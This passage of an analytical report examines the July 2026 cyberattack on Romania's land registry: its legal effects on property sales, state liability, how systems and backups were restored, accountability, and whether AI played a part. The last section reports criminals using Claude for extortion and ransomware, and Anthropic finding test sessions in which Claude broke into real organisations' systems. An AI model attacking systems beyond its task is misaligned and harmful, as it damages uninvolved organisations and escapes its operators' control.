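Ordinary buyers could hardly have predicted a four-week nationwide outage, so it seems weak to argue against them that cyberattacks on public bodies are now foreseeable, especially after the one on Romanian Waters in December 2025. The code also excuses people for a "fortuitous event", which is easier to prove because it only has to be something the person concerned could not foresee or prevent.

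The outage does not excuse every delay. A developer whose building was unfinished on 14 July cannot blame that on the outage, and someone who signed a preliminary contract on 20 July already knew about the problem. Some contracts also define force majeure more narrowly or require written notice within a few days.

Where the excuse applies, it normally only postpones the sale, because Article 1634 suspends an obligation for a reasonable time if the obstacle is temporary. A seller who used the outage to cancel and look for a higher price, or who kept the deposit of a buyer willing to wait, would therefore have a weak case. In July the analysts quoted by Agerpres said that buyers with preliminary contracts needed "additional documents". This probably means written amendments that extend the deadline, which are much cheaper than a lawsuit over what counts as a reasonable time.

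If one side refuses without good reason to complete the sale, the other can ask a court for a judgment that replaces the contract. Article 1669 allows six months for this from the date the parties should have signed. For a sale due on 20 July, the period would end on 20 January 2027. A buyer could argue that the period should start later because nobody could sign in July, but it would be safer not to rely on this.

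A bank that promised an interest rate until the end of July does not have to extend it because the registry was down, unless the offer provides for that. Force majeure can excuse a buyer for being late, but it does not require anyone to compensate the buyer for the extra interest. The same applies to losses from exchange rates, another risk the analysts mentioned. Sellers usually set prices in euros, while many buyers earn and borrow in lei.

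### Whose claim comes first

People who had signed a sale just before the attack faced a greater risk. Suppose Ana signed the sale of her flat to Mihai on Monday 13 July, using an extract the notary had requested the previous Friday. The notary had until Tuesday to apply for registration, but e-Terra was down by Tuesday morning. Mihai might have paid for the flat while the land book still named Ana as the owner.

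The extract had frozen Ana's land book until about 23 July. The end of the freeze hardly mattered during the outage, because nobody could register a claim. But once the registry reopened, one of Ana's creditors could have registered a seizure before Mihai registered his claim.

Read literally, the law favours the creditor, because the freeze lasts ten working days and nothing in the rule extends it when the registry is closed. Mihai's lawyer would reply that the freeze exists to give a buyer time to register, and that ANCPI took this time away. A court might accept that the ten days stopped running on 14 July, but it would then have to rank a creditor who had followed the rules behind a buyer who applied later, which judges may be reluctant to do. A second buyer would be in a weaker position than the creditor if Mihai could show that the second buyer knew about the first sale.

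Only sales signed in the last days before the attack, or in the days after it with a still-valid extract, could lead to this kind of dispute. Most of the sellers probably had no creditors waiting to seize the property. But a buyer in Mihai's position could lose the whole flat, whereas most other victims of the outage lost time or a limited amount of money.

### Does the state owe damages?

An event can be force majeure for a buyer and a seller but not for ANCPI. The agency would find it hard to argue that the event was unavoidable, because it had left the log-in service unpatched for so long.

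Article 52 of the Romanian constitution gives people a right to compensation if a public authority harms them through an unlawful decision or by failing to deal with an application within the legal time limit. The second ground fits the outage quite well, at least for people whose applications were already in the system on 14 July. People who had not yet applied would probably have to rely on general negligence rules and show that ANCPI's fault caused them a definite loss.

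ANCPI could answer that criminals caused the damage and that even a well-protected organisation can fall victim to them. Many losses are also difficult to prove. A seller may say that a buyer withdrew because of the outage, but the buyer may have had other reasons. The extension spared everyone who bought by 30 September the 60,000 or 72,000 lei in extra tax, which would have been the easiest loss to calculate. If buyers missed the second deadline too, ANCPI could argue that their building would have been late anyway.

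Developers may have the best claims for compensation, because they can show what the delay cost them. A developer who owes €10 million at 7% interest pays about €54,000 in four weeks. If the flats were ready for sale on 14 July and the buyers had notary appointments, the developer can fairly easily link that cost to the outage. PACT mentions other costs of unsold homes, including local taxes, security, insurance and maintenance.

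The two million user records taken from the ePay directory could lead to a different kind of claim. Under European data protection law, people can seek compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, in a similar case where hackers had stolen and published the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. A successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the organisation holding the data has to prove that it was adequate, which ANCPI would struggle to do after DNSC's findings. The amount for each person would probably be small, but the total could be large.

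Nobody seems to have reported a lawsuit against ANCPI or the state over these losses by early December 2026. That is not very surprising after less than five months, since people need time to work out what they lost, and many still completed their sales a few weeks late.

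## Rebuilding the systems, August to December 2026

ANCPI switched e-Terra back on at 3 p.m. on Tuesday 11 August, four weeks after its staff found the damage. At first, only notaries and ANCPI's own employees could use the program. The public could not order land book extracts online again until 7 December, nearly five months after the attack (Zamfir 2026, *Anunț oficial ANCPI*).

### New servers for an old program

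ANCPI cut off the affected systems in case they still contained backdoors, reinstalled its software and moved its applications to the government cloud.

The date of the break-in affects the choice of backup. A copy of a server made on 12 July might contain the intruder's tools, so technicians want a copy of the programs from before the afternoon of 10 July. They want the newest copy of the property records they can trust, because each missing day leaves sales out of the registry. Since e-Terra's programs and records were on separate machines, technicians could rebuild the programs from older, clean copies and connect them to an up-to-date database. ANCPI has not described its procedure in such detail, but this would be the normal method.

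But a clean copy of a program still has its old flaws. The log-in service of 9 July predated the intrusion but already had the flaw that let the intruder in the next day. Bursa similarly pointed out that the cloud may be better managed than ANCPI's own server room but does not repair vulnerable code or stop administrators from reusing passwords. The newspaper also asked whether ANCPI had replaced every administrator's password and every certificate that the intruder might have copied, and whether it had closed all sessions still logged in. The agency does not seem to have answered publicly.

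Blaga, ANCPI's director, had said that only the applications would move to the cloud, not the database, and that the search for possible breaches would come afterwards. bne IntelliNews reported in July that ANCPI had also promised an official check of the applications and data before any restart. Officials said on 11 August that the restart followed "checks and tests performed by specialists" (translated in Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s land registration application e-Terra restarted after ransomware attack*). They did not publish the results, so it is unclear whether anyone compared the land books with an older copy, which would be the most convincing test of their integrity.

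ANCPI first forecast that e-Terra would be back by the end of the first week, but it took more than three weeks longer. ANCPI made the forecast before DNSC had worked out how the intruder got in, so it could hardly have known how much it would have to rebuild. The later date of 22 July was only for the move to the cloud. Even if ANCPI met that date, nobody could use e-Terra for another 20 days.

In the release that Agerpres carried on 11 August, the government promised to monitor e-Terra permanently and said that ANCPI would stay in contact with DNSC, the Cyberint centre and the Special Telecommunications Service (STS), which runs secure communications for the state. If permanent monitoring means that someone watches the system at night, it would be a real improvement on the arrangements for the weekend of 11 and 12 July.

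### Which backups survived

ANCPI said in July that it kept backups in several locations and that the attacker had failed to wipe them all. DNSC confirmed that the attacker had deleted backup files. Neither has said how many copies there were, which ones survived or how old they were.

No official statement describes any of the surviving copies as offline. The Risky Business newsletter apparently inferred the "offline copy" mentioned in foreign coverage. A backup in another city is still online if an administrator in Bucharest can delete it over the network, and the intruder had administrators' passwords. Hulea lists the lack of immutable backups, which even an administrator cannot change or delete for a set period, among the basic gaps that made the attack effective. If ANCPI had neither offline nor immutable backups, the remaining copies may have survived mainly because the intruder missed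 them.

Hulea recommends the 3-2-1 rule, under which an organisation keeps three copies of its data on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. Hulea adds that the organisation should test its backups regularly. An untested backup may turn out to be incomplete, or to need a password stored on the server it was supposed to replace.

It is also unclear what ANCPI restored from the backups. Without a decryptor, it had to rebuild the deleted and encrypted machines from backups or install them from scratch. But according to Braincap, ANCPI also said early on that "the database is being restored" from backup copies, which is hard to reconcile with its insistence that the central database was intact.

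ANCPI may have used "database" loosely for its systems in general, or for one of the smaller databases that ran on the virtual machines. Or technicians may have loaded a copy of the property records into a test system to try out the rebuilt e-Terra before connecting it to the real records. The worst possibility, that part of the central database was damaged, is unlikely given DNSC's findings and ANCPI's later, more specific statements. On 9 September Eduard Gheorghe, the head of ANCPI's IT department, told parliament's IT committees that nothing indicated that the databases had been affected. A list of what the agency restored, with the date of each backup, would settle the question.

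### The first two days

On the afternoon of 11 August, registry staff and notaries could use e-Terra mainly to enter the backlog of documents. Staff entered those that had arrived by post, and notaries began to submit the deeds they had drawn up during the outage. Nobody could request an extract that day. Surveyors, bailiffs and court experts got access at 8:30 the next morning, with manuals and instruction videos, while ANCPI held training sessions for its own staff.

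A notary could therefore start work on an entirely new sale on 12 August at the earliest, 29 days after the system went down. Notaries and other users were requesting extracts again by Friday 14 August, when the offices counted 9,584 requests.

Throughout the outage, local offices had accepted applications at the counter, by post and by courier, and had recorded the exact date and time of each to preserve the order of competing claims. The government said staff had to keep this order when they entered the applications in e-Terra.

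ANCPI also extended every extract that was valid at the time of the attack by the number of days the system was down. This greatly reduces the danger to buyers like Mihai, who signed just before the attack and could not register. The freeze on Ana's land book, originally due to end in late July, would still have been in force on 11 August, when Mihai's notary could apply. If one of Ana's creditors had filed for a seizure on paper in the meantime, the registrar would have had to reject it in favour of Mihai's purchase.

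The ten-day limit is set by law, and the government did not say what allowed ANCPI to extend it. A creditor who lost out could still ask a court to decide whether the agency had that power.

The extension also means a notary could in principle have signed a sale in late July or early August using an extract from before the attack. It is unclear how many did. The government said on 11 August that ANCPI had already taken the measure, but did not say when the notaries were told.

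### The backlog

About 94,000 applications were in progress when the attack began. ANCPI issued an internal decision extending their legal deadlines, and promised to assign all available staff to them once e-Terra was running.

Many more requests arrived after the reopening. The land registry offices registered 165,146 requests from 11 to 14 August and resolved about 100,000 from 11 to 17 August, according to Curierul Național's *Aplicația e-Terra funcționează* (2026). They registered 31,608 on 14 August, down from an average of about 44,500 on the previous three days, even though the first day was only an afternoon. The rush was probably easing by the end of the week.

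If the 94,000 older applications are not included in the 165,146, the offices had about 259,000 to process and still had around 159,000 left after the first week. That is roughly 70% more than before the attack, not counting new requests on Monday 17 August. At the first week's pace of about 20,000 a working day, clearing them would have taken another eight working days, even with no new applications.

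These figures are rough because requests differ greatly. An office can issue an extract quickly, but a registrar has to read the deed before entering a sale and may ask for more documents. The 100,000 requests resolved in the first week probably included many of the easy ones, so the remaining requests would have taken more work on average.

ANCPI does not seem to have announced when processing returned to normal. The third-quarter sales figures show little sign of catching up by the end of September, but they could also reflect weaker demand. Agerpres' *Parliament/IT committee hearings* (2026) quotes Mircea Popa, ANCPI's deputy director-general, as telling the parliamentary committees on 9 September that the agency would have fully resumed operations "by next week at the latest". He was talking about the agency's applications as a whole and was far too optimistic.

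### What came back when

| Service | Main users | Restart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| e-Terra | ANCPI staff and notaries | 11 August |
| e-Terra | Surveyors, bailiffs and court experts | 12 August |
| Property titles | Town halls, notaries and surveyors | 18 November |
| MyEterra | Property owners and the general public | 7 December |
| ANCPI's full website | Everyone | 7 December |
| ePay | People buying extracts | Accounts moved to MyEterra, 7 December |

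Popa had expected everything to be working by around mid-September, but several public services were still down then. MyEterra returned 80 days after the end of the week he had named.

ANCPI built the property titles application into e-Terra instead of restoring it as a separate program, according to Agerpres' *MDLPA* (2026). The application's return suggests that the records survived somewhere, which is good news for owners who rely on these older titles. But the ministry did not say whether the attack had damaged the records or technicians had used a backup.

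MyEterra matters mostly to people who want an extract for information, for example to check a property before making an offer. Owners get theirs free, while anyone else pays 20 lei (about $4.50), or 15 lei for an extract from the cadastral plan. Until December, people had to get these extracts from a registry office or through a professional with access to e-Terra. Notaries order the extract for a sale through e-Terra, and had been able to do so since August. Zamfir describes the MyEterra extracts as the ones needed for buying and selling property, which could wrongly suggest that sales were blocked until December.

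ANCPI now requires MyEterra users to set up two-step authentication and change their password. The password change makes the passwords stolen in July useless on ANCPI's site. ANCPI has also moved the ePay accounts into MyEterra and is emailing each ePay user a link to the log-in page.

The emails are riskier because a criminal with the stolen ePay email addresses could send the same people a convincing imitation with a link to a fake log-in page. Users would be safer typing the site's address themselves.

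Two-step authentication for the public also does not protect administrator accounts, which mattered most in the July attack. DNSC recommended a second factor for those accounts too, but ANCPI has not said publicly whether it has introduced one.

It is less clear which systems were still down in December. The attack also stopped the online maps, the Agricultural Register, the address register RENNS, the Owners' Register and the old Register of Transcriptions and Inscriptions. No restart date is known to have been announced for any of these. Some may well be running again, since the restored website is supposed to lead to all the agency's other applications, but ANCPI has not published a list.

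### Who has answered for it

Parliament's IT committees held a public hearing on 9 September. Anton Rog, head of the Cyberint centre at the intelligence service SRI, told them that its investigations had found "compromises and critical vulnerabilities" at ANCPI as early as 2021. He said the centre had informed the prime minister at the time, the development ministry and ANCPI's management, and that SRI had no record of an official reply from ANCPI.

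Rog's statement is more specific than the total of 1,304 warnings to all institutions, because he named ANCPI. The word "compromises" suggests that somebody had already broken into at least one of its systems five years before the attack. He did not say which flaws the warnings covered, so it is still unknown whether ANCPI was warned specifically about its log-in service. SRI has an interest in showing that it did its job, and the letters are not public, but ANCPI could easily publish a reply if it had sent one.

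If Rog's account is right and ANCPI ignored a warning about critical flaws, SRI or the ministry could have followed it up in the years before the attack. DNSC has told 2,400 public institutions about more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, or about 17 each on average, but such notices have little effect if nobody has to act on them.

Rog also told the committees that the attacker had deleted about 1,000 virtual servers, which is probably the source of the higher figure in that day's press. DNSC's written count of about 100 is more reliable.

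Radu Mihaiu, who chairs the IT committee in the Chamber of Deputies, said that dozens or even hundreds of institutions could be in ANCPI's position at any time. He blamed managers who did not understand the danger, and pointed to components that no maintenance contract covered. That may partly answer Bursa's question about who was supposed to update the vulnerable software at ANCPI. IT About IT looked after the antivirus software, and Wing Leading Edge had the contract to maintain e-Terra. The log-in service for ePay may have been neither firm's responsibility, in which case ANCPI was supposed to update it.

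Marius Humelnicu, a Social Democrat senator, asked at the same hearing why the head of ANCPI had neither resigned nor been dismissed. No resignation or dismissal appears to have been announced since. According to Agerpres (2026), Romania had a new prime minister, Luca Niculescu, by 26 October. The development ministry, which oversees ANCPI, had a new minister by November. There is no sign that the attack caused these changes.

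Other consequences have been few:

- **Criminal inquiry.** It was under way in July. Prosecutors have announced no arrest or charge, and have not publicly named a suspect.
- **Data protection.** The regulator has announced no penalty. European law normally requires an organisation to report a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, and ANCPI has not said whether it did. Any fine would be small, because Law 190/2018 limits fines for Romanian public bodies to 200,000 lei, and the regulator must first issue a warning and give the body time to correct the problem. For two million records, the maximum works out at a tenth of a leu each.
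- **Cybersecurity rules.** DNSC has announced no penalty against ANCPI.
- **Audit and parliament.** Neither the Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, nor the committees seem to have published findings on the attack.
- **Money and law.** SRI's large tender for protecting public infrastructure came two weeks after the attack, but a purchase of that size takes months to prepare, so SRI had probably planned it earlier. The 22 million lei that the ministry released in November was for contractors who survey land, not for security. The only new law was the one on VAT.

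Five months is long enough for the agency to explain which managers received the 2021 warnings and what they did with them, though it is a short time for a criminal case against someone who may be abroad.

### Ukraine and Slovakia

Two other countries in the region had recently lost access to their property registers. On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack took down the registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, including those for property rights, companies, births and marriages. The ministry blamed Russia. A pro-Russian group called XakNet claimed to have deleted the databases and their backups, including copies kept in Poland.

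Ukrainian officials first expected to restore the most important registers in about two weeks. On 20 January 2025, after about a month, they announced that all the registers were working again and said that no data had been lost. At least one usable copy must therefore have been out of the attackers' reach, and XakNet's claim about the backups, like ByteToBreach's, was an unreliable guide to the outcome.

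Slovakia's case is closer to Romania's, because ransomware hit the authority that runs the national cadastre. The attack came in the first days of January 2025 and forced the land registry offices to close. The agriculture minister, Richard Takáč, said the authority would restore its systems from backups. The offices reopened in stages over the following weeks.

Romania seems to have had an advantage over both, since the intruder did not reach its central database. Even so, notaries waited four weeks, about as long as Ukraine needed to restore all its registers. Romania lost no records, but it still had to do most of the work of rebuilding the servers around the database, replacing the passwords and checking for hidden access. That work can take weeks, while copying a database back from a backup often takes hours or days.

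The five months ANCPI took to restore the public services are harder to excuse, because Ukraine restored far more registers in a fifth of the time, during a war. ANCPI did have good reasons to put notaries and surveyors first, and people could still get an extract at the counter. It also used the time to merge ePay into MyEterra and the property titles into e-Terra, so it has fewer separate systems to patch.

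## Whether AI played a part

Nobody has published evidence that the intruder used AI to attack ANCPI. The attack still appeared in AI news, in a year when AI companies' own test models were breaking into real systems. The intruder may have used AI but didn't need it, since one skilled person can exploit known flaws and reused passwords in a little over three days.

"Using AI" can also mean different things. By July 2026 programmers used AI assistants every day, so ByteToBreach may well have asked one to explain an error message or translate a Romanian file name. It would matter much more if an AI model had written the encryption program, or had moved through ANCPI's network as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.

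### Who has mentioned AI

Neither Hulea nor Rescana reports any finding about AI in DNSC's technical analysis. Rescana lists the 26 attack techniques that DNSC identified, with their codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Since 2024 the catalogue has had an entry for obtaining AI tools, which DNSC did not use. This is weak evidence that AI played no part, because the entry is in the part of the catalogue that covers preparations, and DNSC listed only what the intruder did inside ANCPI's systems.

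DNSC's director, Cîmpean, blamed known flaws and leaked passwords in his July interview, and The Record's account of it does not mention AI. The government's releases in July and August dealt with the damage and the restart. No official appears to have raised AI since, either in DNSC's statement of 3 September or in the reported testimony to parliament on 9 September.

The private researchers don't mention AI either. TLPBLACK's summary does not discuss whether an AI model helped write bytetocrypt. KELA's profile of ByteToBreach, updated three days after the attack came to light, does not list AI among the methods used.

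According to the TLPBLACK summary that Khushal reposted, the person who gave the 17 July interview said the attack involved no zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker). DNSC's findings support this. Because ANCPI's software was old, the attackers did not need an AI model to discover new flaws. The interview passages that other outlets quoted do not mention AI.

ByteToBreach had answered questions at greater length in April, after attacks on a Nigerian bank and Nigeria's company registry. In Web Security Lab's *I Spoke With ByteToBreach*, the hacker attributes the company registry break-in to an exposed service and a configuration mistake. Files ByteToBreach published from that break-in show an ordinary security-testing program in use. The hacker also said they would rather take malware apart or "experiment with new technologies in my lab" than attack companies. Those technologies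 could include AI, but the interview's ten questions seem to have been about the victims and the stolen data, so ByteToBreach had no particular reason to mention it.

Only the blog *Hunting ByteToBreach* directly raises the possibility that AI played a part. The blogger, who writes as TinKode, says it is unclear how much of ByteToBreach's work relies on AI rather than traditional methods, and suggests that AI tools could help explain the hacker's rapid progress. That suggestion depends on the blogger's theory that ByteToBreach was still a beginner in November 2024, and it doesn't apply if the hacker really has 16 years of experience.

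The blog also lists an account called "bytetobreach" on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and names AI among the interests it traces to the hacker's older accounts. These details are the closest that public evidence comes to suggesting AI played a part. But many programmers have Hugging Face accounts, the blogger does not say what this one contains, and it may belong to someone else.

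The investigators' silence about AI is only weak evidence that the intruder didn't use it. If the initial estimate that the intruder made serious use of AI is 50%, and investigators would find and mention such use one time in ten, their silence lowers the estimate to about 47%. If they would mention it half the time, the estimate falls to 33%. The 33% figure would be more appropriate if investigators had the attacker's computer, but they had mainly the victim's.

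### How AI use came to light in other attacks

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, described a hacker who had used Claude to find, attack and blackmail at least 17 organisations. According to Anthropic's threat intelligence report, the attacks took place within about a month, and the victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The hacker used Claude to help get into networks, collect passwords, choose which files to steal, set ransom demands based on the victims' finances, and draft the ransom notes. The hacker threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting it, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The Romanian news site Informat.ro covered the case.

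Anthropic discovered this because the hacker was using its service, so it could see what the hacker asked for and what Claude did in response. It closed the accounts. The victims might never have known that Claude was involved, because to them a command that Claude wrote looks much like one that a person typed.

The same report describes a case relevant to bytetocrypt, in which a seller based in Britain used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have built the working parts, including the encryption, without Claude's help. Anthropic did not give a number of victims, since the seller's customers would have carried out any attacks.

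A later case in Mexico involved data theft but no reported extortion. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* describes how attackers broke into at least ten government agencies, starting with the federal tax authority in December 2025. Investigators found more than 1,000 prompts (written instructions) that the attackers had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attackers used it to analyse weaknesses, write attack scripts and produce reports, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to go through the stolen data. The campaign exposed about 195 million records.

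*Hunting ByteToBreach* also lists Mexico's tax authority among the organisations linked to ByteToBreach, with the date 26 December 2025. If the same person was behind both, that would be an important clue about the attack on ANCPI, but nobody appears to have shown a connection. Large tax authorities attract many hackers, and none of the other Mexican bodies that ThaiCERT names is on the blog's list. Investigators with access to the Mexican prompts could check them for links to ByteToBreach's known accounts.

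### Looking for the same traces at ANCPI

An AI company could search its account records for ANCPI's server names, pieces of the stolen code or the email addresses that ByteToBreach published. No company has announced a match or said that it looked.

Such a search can find incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, after OpenAI reported an incident of its own, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test sessions of its models. It found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Mediafax's *După OpenAI, și Anthropic admite că modelele sale au atacat sisteme reale* (2026). There is no sign that ANCPI was an accidental victim of this kind, and somebody using a name that criminals had known for a year offered its data for sale.

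Even a thorough search by every AI company could miss the use of AI, because some capable models are free to download. A hacker who runs one on a private computer leaves no records with an AI company.

KELA linked two Algerian computers infected with infostealers to ByteToBreach. The saved log-ins on them included an email service, Instagram and a money-transfer service. KELA mentions no AI service among them, but the infections date from 2022 and early 2024, so the log-ins are weak evidence of how ByteToBreach worked in 2026.

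**Prompts and logs** would be the best evidence, as they were in Mexico. Police usually get them by seizing the attacker's computer or a server the attacker rented. Romanian prosecutors have announced no arrest, and nobody has reported a seizure. DNSC did identify an outside server that the intruder sent files to. If police obtain a copy of its contents, they may find out whether an AI agent was giving the commands.

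ANCPI's own machines are less likely to hold evidence of AI use, because an attacker would normally run the model elsewhere and send only the resulting commands to the victim. According to Rescana, the intruder left behind tools including Sliver and Ligolo-ng. Anyone can download these two programs, and human hackers were using them before AI agents became common, but an agent could operate them too.

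If AI wrote the encryption program, the code might contain unusually thorough comments or calls to functions that do not exist. The clearest sign of AI would be instructions to a language model inside the program. The security firm ESET found ransomware with such instructions in August 2025, but it was a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study.

TLPBLACK reports nothing of the kind in bytetocrypt. The program's defects are poor evidence either way. It announces success after failing, a fault that could come from a chatbot or from a person in a hurry. TLPBLACK describes a good developer who knew little about ransomware, which would fit an experienced programmer working alone and someone who had an AI model fill the gaps equally well. The intruder ran bytetocrypt in compiled form, which normally lacks the programmer's comments, so the original source code would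 be far more informative.

**Pace.** In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. At the busiest times Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to read the results and decide what to do next.

At ANCPI, the intruder took over between one and three important systems a day from Friday to Monday. A person can keep up that pace and still sleep. An AI agent might have been quicker, but it might also have waited for its operator to approve each stage.

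Dates alone are too coarse to distinguish a person from an AI agent. DNSC could learn more from the exact times of individual commands, where logs survive. Long breaks at the same time each night would suggest a person at the keyboard, while hours of varied commands without a pause, each responding to the last result, would suggest an agent. Speed alone would not indicate an agent, because ordinary scripts also run fast.

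ByteToBreach's wider record is more ambiguous. The blog has 60 entries from February 2025 to July 2026, a little over three a month. Eleven are from September 2025, not so far below the 17 victims in about a month that Anthropic documented. The entries for three government bodies, including ANCPI, are dated between 14 and 29 July 2026.

But there were fewer separate break-ins than victims. Two of the September entries are the Spanish and German businesses of the same telecom company, Telefónica. The hacker told Web Security Lab that the Nigerian payments company Remita was never a target, and that all access to it came through Sterling Bank. Many of the dates may also be when ByteToBreach advertised the data rather than when it was stolen, so the thefts listed in a busy month could have been spread over several months. A hacker with a good supply of stolen passwords could probably manage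 this pace without AI.

### Should it count as evidence about AI risk?

The argument that AI played a part starts with the methods of ANCPI's attacker, which required little invention. The intruder matched old software to published flaws, collected passwords and tried them elsewhere, all of which AI models can increasingly do. *Primul atac cibernetic realizat complet automatizat cu ajutorul AI, raportat de Google* (Ilie, 2026) covers Google's November report that Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that finds and exploits flaws without human help. That may have been the first fully automated attack. *Sistemele informatice ale mai multor agenţii americane, sparte cu instrumente AI* (Marin, 2026) reported on 5 December that hackers with links to China were suspected of using advanced AI tools to get into several US government agencies.

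If AI can do this work, the supply of skilled criminals no longer limits the number of attacks. A hacker who needs a long weekend for each victim can attempt about 50 break-ins a year. Twenty AI agents working at the same rate could attempt 1,000. They would find plenty of targets among the Romanian institutions that DNSC has warned. Even a low success rate could do serious damage, since one intrusion stopped property sales for four weeks.

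The governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have warned that attacks based on AI models are only months away, according to Income Magazine's *Atacurile cibernetice bazate pe AI, mai aproape decât se credea*. Criminals were already using AI in 2025, so the governments presumably meant more capable or more independent systems.

This argument is about what could happen to an institution like ANCPI, and most of the evidence for it comes from other attacks. We can't tell from the July attack how much AI adds to the danger, because we don't know whether the intruder used AI or what would have happened without it. On the public evidence, the attack illustrates the damage a criminal can do with older methods at least as well as it illustrates the danger of AI.

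A later CERT-EU threat brief lists the attack on Hungary's treasury, which the blog also counts among ByteToBreach's attacks, under disruptive and destructive attacks. It lists unauthorised actions by models from Meta and other companies under a separate heading for AI. It seems right to keep the ANCPI attack separate from AI incidents too, unless prompts or account records turn up showing that AI was used.

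A patch from 2021 would have closed the way in, and a second login factor might well have protected vCenter. Both would have worked just as well against an AI agent using the same route. Calling it an AI attack would therefore also understate ANCPI's responsibility, because it could suggest that the agency faced a new kind of opponent against which ordinary precautions were useless.
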